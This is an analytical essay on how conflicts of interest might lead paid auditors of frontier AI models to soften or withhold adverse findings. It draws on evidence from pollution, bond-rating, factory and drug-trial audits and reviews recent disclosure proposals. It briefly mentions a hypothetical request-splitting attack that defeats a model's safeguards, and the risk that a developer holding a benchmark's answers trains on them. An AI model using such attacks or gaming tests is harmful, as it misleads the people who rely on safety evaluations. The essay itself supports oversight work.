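Bova et al. built a formal model of a related problem, an auditor's incentive to look hard for unsafe companies. In the model, a government licenses and pays private auditors but can't tell good ones from bad. Each auditor decides whether to invest in high-quality testing. In the main version, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money before any government payment. A low-quality auditor catches none and breaks even.

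In Bova et al.'s model, AI companies see how good their auditor is and then decide whether to develop safely. A company that skips precautions works faster and is more likely to reach the market first, but it risks a disaster. Over time, auditors and companies copy peers who are doing better. The model matters most in what Bova et al. call the dilemma zone, where companies would skip precautions if left alone and society would be better off if they didn't.

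In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work. When an auditor invests in good tests, companies notice and behave safely, so the auditor has nobody to catch, earns no bounty and is left with its loss of 1. Auditors learn not to invest, and the companies stay unsafe.

Bova et al. propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that failed to detect unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 1.2, good testing costs an extra 1, and companies behave safely only when their auditor is good. A good auditor keeps the payment and ends with 0.2 after the cost of testing. A bad one lets an unsafe company through, forfeits the payment and ends with 0. Auditors therefore earn more by investing in good testing, as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost. In the simulations, many auditors in the dilemma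 zone do invest, and unsafe behaviour falls. The scheme collapses if even a fifth of the money is given as bounties instead.

In Bova et al.'s model, auditors may fail to look for problems, but they never hide what they find. Bova et al. acknowledge that they do not model regulatory capture, in which companies win over those who are supposed to check them. They warn that a company's rewards for a friendly auditor could outweigh anything the government offers. They also argue that a company would struggle to collude with most of a large group of auditors. That helps if someone else assigns the auditor, for instance through a pooled fund, but a company that chooses its own auditor has to collude with only one.

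Still, the repayment rule could discourage withholding. If a government discovers unsafe behaviour that an auditor did not report, it can reclaim the money without proving whether the auditor missed the problem or hid it. In the worked example, the repayment would add to L, and with q at 0.1 it would have to exceed $20 million to make publishing the better choice. Repayment therefore works much better if the government can also raise the chance of discovery, which requires it to monitor developers itself. The incentives also worked less well when Bova et al. cut the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

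Formal work from 2026 comes closer to addressing withholding, but in settings unlike a frontier audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) draws on economic research into auditing, but its auditors are AI models, not firms. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) considers auditors who might take a bribe to approve a malicious "skill", an add-on for a language model. The auditors vote, and those on the losing side forfeit part of a deposit. Telling the truth is the only stable strategy if most auditors are honest, the reward for a correct vote exceeds the bribe, and the penalty exceeds the reward. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, the malicious ones gradually lost their deposits and reputations.

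The scheme works because several auditors examine the same thing, so a false verdict stands out. But a frontier developer may let only one evaluator see its internal evidence on a given question, which leaves no other verdict to compare. The developer's "bribe" can also be years of future work, which may well be worth more than any reward for a single honest report.

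## Evidence that auditors chosen by their clients hold back

To show that an auditor held back, researchers need to know what it could have reported. Nobody has done this for AI audits, but researchers have come close in several older trades. They mostly found that auditors were more lenient when the company they audited paid them, although the size of the effect varied a lot.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

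Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

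In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The researchers picked each of the 233 plants' auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. At first, every auditor got the same fee, about $900, which covered the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

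Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, so the comparison shows how they normally behaved. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. In the audits, 73% of readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the back-checks.

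Under the new system, that gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported readings as within the limit less often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the new system.

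Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punishes extreme violations most harshly, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to 0.14 or 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

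Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which ones worked. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can pick a lenient one. If the researchers choose the auditor but nobody checks its readings, the plant can pay the auditor on the side.

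There are some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the new system if the colleges had recently back-checked their work there. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, and they call the second result tentative. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that a central fund for AI audits would work without the other parts.

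Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can become much more honest when their incentives change, but AI auditors probably don't report falsely on the same huge scale. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling a cheap formality, whereas AI evaluators may spend weeks reading a developer's records. The Gujarat auditors invented numbers just under the limit because that was cheaper than measuring. For dust, the back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, and an auditor trying to flatter those plants would have reported the low figures.

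Gujarat's remedy would also be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to assign them at random, but frontier AI has only a handful of credible evaluators, and the same names recur. METR, for example, already works inside Anthropic and is also among the OpenAI assessors whom Mowshowitz discusses. Back-checks work for dust measurements because two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar numbers. Two AI evaluators may get different results just because one wrote better prompts, and Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the science of testing.

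Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. The White House accord gives nobody comparable power over AI developers, so more honest audits might not change their behaviour as much.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change in the American bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

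*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

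Jiang and colleagues estimate that ratings rose by a modest average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up by a full category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those where S&P could expect a higher fee or the issuer had weaker credit.

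However, S&P's ratings may have risen because it had better information, since an issuer might tell more to an agency it has hired. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies that charged investors. Better information could also explain why only some ratings rose, if private information matters most for weaker borrowers. S&P may also have both learned more and become a little more generous.

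AI evaluators face the same ambiguity, because they learn far more when a developer cooperates. An embedded evaluator that judges a model safer than outside critics do may have seen reassuring evidence that the critics lack, or it may be protecting its access to the developer. Researchers can check which rating agency was right by seeing which bonds eventually default, but AI catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar record for evaluators. There may also be no second evaluator to serve as a comparison, as Moody's did.

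### Factory audits and who paid for them

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations that auditors recorded, including breaches of rules on child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety.

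Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The statistical model compares each factory with itself at different times, so the result doesn't just reflect permanently better factories paying for their own audits.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Short and colleagues mainly studied the make-up of audit teams, and they included payment as a control variable, which they adjusted for while testing other ideas. The payer was not assigned at random, although the brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they did not base this decision on a factory's record. There were also no back-checks, so the researchers could not compare the auditors' counts with the true number of violations.

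The makeup of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer than other teams. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors keep looking at the same issues and come to see things as the managers do. The same could happen to embedded evaluators, who may spend months with the same colleagues, though they also have more time than factory auditors to learn where problems are likely to be.

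Payment could influence auditors more in AI than in this study, because the brands usually wanted to know about violations at their suppliers, which could cause a scandal that damaged the brand. The brands normally chose which factories to audit, and even an auditor paid by the factory had reason to give these large customers the accurate reports they wanted. A developer that hires its own evaluator is both the customer and the subject of the audit, so no one else is pressing the evaluator for accurate reports unless the developer's board or a regulator does.

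Short and colleagues also describe a case that shows how hard it is to explain a clean report afterwards. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected international standard, which forbids both. The certificate alone can't show whether the auditors missed the hazards, ignored them, or visited when the doors were open.

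### Negative drug trials that nobody published

The best count of unpublished results comes from antidepressant trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. It must state its methods in advance and later submit the results, so the FDA has a list of these trials regardless of how they turned out.

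Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used this list to look for missing results. They searched for journal articles matching 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and asked the manufacturers whether any they could not find had been published.

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only 3 were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. A doctor who read all the articles would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the articles than in the FDA's full data.

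The 11 misleading articles resemble softened audit reports. Each covered a trial whose planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine articles omitted that result and two gave it less prominence, and all 11 highlighted a more favourable one instead. Twice as many trials went unpublished as appeared in a flattering form, although the earlier worked example suggested that softened audit reports should be more common than withheld ones. One likely reason is that few readers knew a given trial existed, so leaving it unpublished carried little risk.

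Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The trials also weren't independent audits, since companies ran them to win approval for their own drugs. The closest match in AI is a developer that decides which outside test results to include in its own document about a model. The FDA saw all the trial results, so only doctors and patients were missing the negative ones. By contrast, the White House accord doesn't require any regulator to see an audit report.

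Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones. By the 2022 paper's count, the share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. New requirements to register trials and report their results were introduced between the two periods and are a plausible cause. But the paper only compares two periods, with few trials, and one drug, vilazodone, accounts for five of the eight negative trials that were not reported accurately.

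### What published AI evaluations can show

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's list, so researchers have to start from what evaluators published. The largest such study is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each came from testing, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

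Casper and his co-authors then looked for evidence that anyone had acted on the findings. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was concrete, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. They found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

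The 86% figure would include any cases where a developer quietly fixed a flaw or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, so it doesn't measure how many serious warnings companies ignored. The sample may also miss many of the best responses, because when an evaluator reports a flaw privately before release and the developer fixes it, neither may ever publish anything.

The study also can't show how many findings evaluators withheld, and the Belfer Center doesn't present it as a measure of that. It would find the same 211 serious problems whether evaluators had published everything they discovered or had discovered 422 and withheld half. Collecting more published reports wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show the total that evaluators found. The share of findings that were adverse, only about 19%, doesn't show whether any were withheld either, since nobody knows what the share should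 be. Gujarat's auditors reported too few violations, but we know this only because the engineering colleges went back and took measurements.

Withholding could also bias comparisons between developers. If evaluators are most cautious with developers who react badly to criticism, the developers who tolerate it will have longer public records of problems. Someone who ranked developers by their published adverse findings might then rank the more open ones as more dangerous.

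Outsiders often can't tell how many tests were run. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how developers use outside testers. Google DeepMind paid its testers and let them choose their methods. The testers then gave their analyses and raw data to the company, whose own staff rated the severity of the problems and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers, so outsiders would not know whom to ask about the tests.

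Still, dependence on developers does not always stop evaluators from publishing adverse findings. METR twice criticised Anthropic's reasoning about risk in 2026, before and after it gained wider access to the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to a series of evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers, including reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

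This is weaker evidence that evaluators publish nearly everything they find. Even under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported about 16% of readings as above the limit, when the true figure was about 44%. A reader who saw only their reports would have seen many adverse findings and might have concluded that the auditors were frank. METR is also unusual. It is funded by donations and says it does these evaluations partly to try out arrangements for outside testing, so it has a special reason to show that an evaluator can work with developers and still publish. A consultancy that audits one developer among hundreds of clients may behave differently.

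Researchers could better estimate how much paid AI evaluators hold back by adapting methods from the older studies. After a model's release, they could compare how a paid evaluator and an unpaid one describe the same weakness, much as Jiang and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's. A consistent difference would be some evidence that payment affects reporting, although the paid evaluator might also have had better access. Researchers could also commission back-checks of a random sample of published tests, if developers kept the tested version of the model available. Neither method would uncover findings from internal records that only one evaluator had seen.

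A register that listed each audit when it began would show which audits never led to a report, though not what the auditors found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an exit clause that lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. This is bad for anyone who needed the findings, but outsiders could still count the reviews that ended this way, as they could with a register. If one developer used the clause in six reviews out of ten and its rivals never did, customers and regulators would have good reason to ask why.

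## Disclosing conflicts of interest and the terms of an audit

The mildest remedy is to require the auditor to disclose its arrangement with the developer, which still chooses and pays the auditor. A full disclosure covers who paid for the audit, how much of the auditor's income comes from that client, what access the auditor had, what it was not allowed to see, and who reviewed the text before publication.

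In the earlier example of the faulty network safeguards, the auditor might disclose that the developer paid it $1.5 million, 30% of the auditor's income that year. It might also disclose that it had the final version of the model for three weeks but no records of past incidents, that the developer turned down its request to interview the security team, and that the developer's lawyers read two drafts. Readers would then know what the auditor could not have checked, and none of this information would help an attacker or a rival.

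The share of an auditor's income that comes from a client matters more than the size of the fee, because $1.5 million is little to a global consultancy but could decide whether a small non-profit survives. Gifts also matter, such as the free use of OpenAI's models that METR and Redwood disclosed in their Hugging Face report. Contracts under negotiation matter too, because the hope of future work is a large part of the conflict of interest.

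### The AEF-1 standard

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard and checklist. The non-profit lab Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Early adopters of AEF-1 include METR, which used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

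AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires evaluators to disclose any stake that a competitor of the company under evaluation holds in them. Bak-Coleman argues that these rules leave large gaps. He says that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the ownership rule does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also says that the standard is lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

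One example of the gaps in the disclosure rules involves a brother and sister who set up an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were lukewarm.

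Most of these gaps would be easy to close. A checklist can cover jobs in the past two years, consulting work, job talks and close relatives. Donors' holdings are harder to cover because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, though it could ask the largest ones.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't deal with a developer's power over future access. A longer checklist wouldn't help, because nearly every evaluator hopes to get access again. If they all disclosed this, readers couldn't use the disclosure to tell a compromised evaluator from a tough one.

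Bak-Coleman overstates his case when he writes that the guidelines cover up evaluations that are "clearly captured". Gaps in a rule show what an evaluator could do without breaking it, but not that any evaluator did so. His best example also partly weakens his argument, because METR itself disclosed a team member's job talks with Anthropic, the kind of tie he says AEF-1 misses. But a standard that relies on evaluators to disclose more than it requires will work worst with the evaluators who most need it.

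### The open letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions, appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. It had more than 100 signatories at publication and now has more than 200, according to Transluce. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Some signatories run organisations that developers might hire as evaluators, so they would benefit from better terms.

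To be independent, evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. A frontier developer should not own, govern or do other significant business with an evaluator embedded with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds. These rules are stricter than disclosure alone because they exclude some evaluators. They still allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee, so the evaluator may still hope to be rehired. The letter also doesn't define "significant", so people could disagree about whether a particular contract is allowed.

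Each developer should embed more than one evaluation organisation, covering the main areas of risk, and should encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. Often only one evaluator sees the evidence, and this could help, depending on how the developer divides the work. If one organisation examines biological weapons and another examines cyberattacks, neither can notice what the other left out.

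Under the transparency condition, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should limit nondisclosure agreements and let evaluators speak promptly and directly to the board. They should also allow the release of findings and evidence after a redaction process with a time limit and a short list of permitted reasons for redacting. This condition covers most of the disclosures in the example above. It also adds the right to speak to the board, which stops managers from filtering a bad result before the directors hear it.

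**Protection from retaliation.** A developer should not punish an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The signatories want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that makes them confident they will still be paid after an adverse finding. This condition changes an auditor's incentives more than any of the other four. In the earlier worked example, it would lower d, the amount by which publishing reduces the auditor's chance of keeping its work. The letter does not specify who would provide the funding.

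Embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should be able to use the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and to talk candidly with staff one to one. A common standard like this would simplify disclosure, because an evaluator could state that it had the same access as the company's senior risk staff and then list any exceptions.

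The signatories describe the list as incomplete. The letter is not currently binding, but they want standards bodies or governments to codify and enforce conditions like these. They also want embedded evaluation to supplement, not replace, other outside scrutiny, such as access for independent researchers.

### Cooling-off periods and limits on other work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence, and would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. A public register would be a sensible place for these disclosures, because a single report covers only one client, while a register would show if an auditor earned, say, 70% of its income from two developers that share an investor.

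They also propose cooling-off periods. Someone who leaves a developer would have to wait before auditing, and an auditor would have to wait before taking a job in the industry. The second wait would deal with the brother in Bak-Coleman's story far better than disclosure could, because the job offer would be worth much less to him if he could not accept it for a year. But few people have the skills to audit frontier models, and what they know goes out of date quickly. A long wait could put good candidates off auditing, especially if developers pay several times as much.

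Brundage and colleagues think a flat fee is not enough and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The letter's ban on payments tied to findings does not go that far.

An auditor can earn more from selling a client other services than from the audit itself. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Challenging Enron's accounts could have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress went beyond requiring disclosure of such fees and barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The letter's condition on other significant business would place a similar limit on AI auditors.

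Somebody also needs to check an auditor's disclosures, because otherwise readers have only the auditor's word that its list of conflicts is complete. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the same 2002 law. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could punish auditors by revoking their accreditation. In the meantime, the group wants companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors.

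### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on the day the letter came out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's Faculty unit will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluation.

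Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluator's work directly. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled or government source, but says it is going ahead because neither exists yet. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

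Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). TechInformed reported at the time that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc notes that Accenture's deployment of the tool is the largest. Accenture also sells its clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic.

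Faculty, which evaluates Anthropic's models, is part of Accenture, a large Anthropic customer that also makes money by persuading other businesses to use those models. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for corporate networks, the report could hurt sales in another part of Accenture. That could give Faculty a reason to withhold the finding even if Anthropic made no threats.

The $1 billion is what each side expects to spend on building capacity, not a fee, so it is less alarming than it looks. Even if Anthropic paid its whole share to Accenture, that would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily withstand losing that income, unlike a small evaluator losing its main client. It also has some bargaining power, since Anthropic would presumably not want to lose such a big customer. Accenture's earnings from services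 built on Claude would be more useful for judging the conflict. Accenture's own $1 billion matters too, because a firm that has spent that much on evaluating frontier models needs the few developers that build them to keep hiring it.

The agreement clearly fails the letter's condition on independence, because a joint business group and the largest deployment of Claude Code are significant commercial business on any ordinary reading. The same shareholders and top executives benefit from both sides of the business, even if, as Anthropic might argue, Faculty is a specialist unit with its own staff.

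The agreement does better on access. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, including being able to watch models in training and speak directly to staff. This is close to the letter's condition, but the letter specifies highly privileged employees, and an ordinary employee may see much less. Anthropic has also since brought in METR, which partly meets the condition of having several evaluators. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, so if both evaluators examined the same risk, comparing their reports could be informative.

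Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to report incidents and better inform the public about risks. That expectation is weaker than a right to publish, particularly since Anthropic itself says there is no settled way for such evaluators to report. Protection from retaliation looks weakest of all, because Anthropic provides the funding and only "expects" to keep investing. Accenture's size may protect it from retaliation better than the terms do.

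There is a fair case for choosing Accenture. It knows how large businesses use AI, which specialist evaluators may not, and its many clients would suffer if Claude failed them. Accenture therefore has some reason to want problems fixed, though it could get them fixed by telling Anthropic privately.

The announcement was quite good disclosure. Anthropic had already publicised the business partnership, and it volunteered that its own funding arrangement was not how things should work, so Stanciuc could connect the two facts within a day. But someone reading an Accenture report on Claude in 2028 may never have seen the 2026 announcement. The conflict therefore needs to appear in each report, next to the conclusions it might affect.

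### FrontierMath

In another case, the contract kept the conflict secret. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult original mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians it had recruited. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored over 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's support for the project until around that date, in a revised version of its paper.

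In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much of the data until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some contributors had known that an AI lab was involved, but Epoch had not consistently informed all of them.

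Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch kept back for testing. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but Besiroglu described this agreement as verbal.

FrontierMath is a test, not an audit, and there is no evidence that Epoch hid an adverse finding or that OpenAI cheated. The case matters here because readers took the 25% as a result on an independent test, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers. OpenAI's access was arguably more important to disclose than its funding. A developer can pay for a test without seeing the questions, but a developer that has them could train on them or keep choosing the version of its model that does best on them.

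Disclosure did help people to check. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the publicly released o3 model and got a score of about 10%, which gave customers a figure to compare with OpenAI's. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a more elaborate setup, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model was also not the same as the one from December.

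Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. Once Epoch had signed, it could not disclose the conflict without breaking its contract. Other evaluators therefore have to insist on the right to name their client and describe the terms before any work starts, and be willing to refuse the work without it. The limits on nondisclosure agreements that the letter calls for would make this easier, since a small organisation would no longer be alone in asking.

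### Whether disclosure makes auditors more honest

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, because an auditor that names its client still wants that client's business. Some experiments also suggest that disclosure can make advice worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid people to guess accurately the value of coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more for higher guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 for guessers who did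 not know, and they earned less.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the other person to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once the other person has been warned. The second explanation seems more worrying for AI audits, because an evaluator that has already disclosed that the developer paid for its work might try less hard to keep a harsh sentence in the report.

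The experiment probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in an audit. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose, no third person looked into the jar, and the advisers couldn't refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. An evaluator can decline to sell consulting to a developer it audits, and its staff can put off discussing jobs with the developer until the report is out. A disclosure rule might lead some to avoid these conflicts, but not dependence on the developer for access, which an evaluator of unreleased models can't avoid.

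Defenders of disclosure reply that it lets readers discount what they are told, but readers can't easily know by how much. Researchers studying other trades found leniency that ranged from modest in bond ratings and factory audits to huge in pollution audits in Gujarat. A reader who learns only that a developer paid its evaluator can't tell which of these cases is the best guide. Readers would also discount a scrupulous evaluator's report as much as a pliable one's if both had the same client. And while readers can discount the claims in a report, they can't adjust for an omitted finding without some idea of what it was.

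A better argument for disclosure is that it shows other people what to check. If an evaluator states that it tested an early version of the safeguards and never saw the incident records, a rival can test the released version, and a journalist or a director can ask for the records. That raises q, the chance that someone exposes an auditor for withholding a finding. In the worked example, q would have to more than double before publishing became the auditor's better choice. An increase that large seems plausible for safeguards on a released model, but much less so for internal records that only one evaluator has read.

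## Who controls the text of an audit report

Even an auditor that discloses every term of its contract may not control the text of its report, because the contract can let the developer change it. Developers' powers range from commenting on the report to forbidding its publication. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators, then negotiated the limits of that freedom with them in private.

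### Four degrees of control

The weakest power a developer can have over a report is the right to comment on it. The developer reads the draft and sends its objections, but the auditor decides whether to accept them and can publish every finding. In the example of the faulty network safeguards, the developer could point out that the auditor had miscounted the successful attacks, or argue that "can fail" is fairer than "fails". Comments may still sway an auditor that wants to keep its access, as the changes of tone in METR's Hugging Face report suggest.

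A confidentiality review lets the developer remove specified secrets. How much readers see depends almost entirely on how the contract defines a secret. If the definition covers attack instructions and training methods, readers don't learn that the attack split the request, but they still learn that it worked in 46 of 50 attempts. A broader definition, such as the "any non-public information" used for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, also lets the developer remove the success rate, since nobody has published it. A right that broad is close to editorial control, and the main safeguard is METR's right to tell readers about the cuts.

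A developer that must approve the whole text can object to a sentence for any reason. It rarely has to refuse outright, because it can delay approval until the auditor softens "the safeguard fails almost every time" to "the safeguard could be stronger". The published report then has no obvious omission to make readers suspicious. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had this power over METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.

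A contract can keep an audit report from the public by making it private from the start or by letting the developer veto publication after reading it. The first option at least treats good and bad results alike, whereas a veto lets the developer release favourable reports and block the rest. The public then sees a skewed selection, much as doctors did when they could read only the published antidepressant trials.

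### The promises and the negotiations

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 22 September OpenAI published a document that endorsed editorial independence for outside assessors. It also acknowledged a need to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

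Both statements are compatible with a confidentiality review, at least if secrets are defined narrowly, but neither is compatible with a right to approve the whole text. Amodei spoke of key findings, which leaves room to cut the evidence behind them, and OpenAI explicitly made an exception for secrets.

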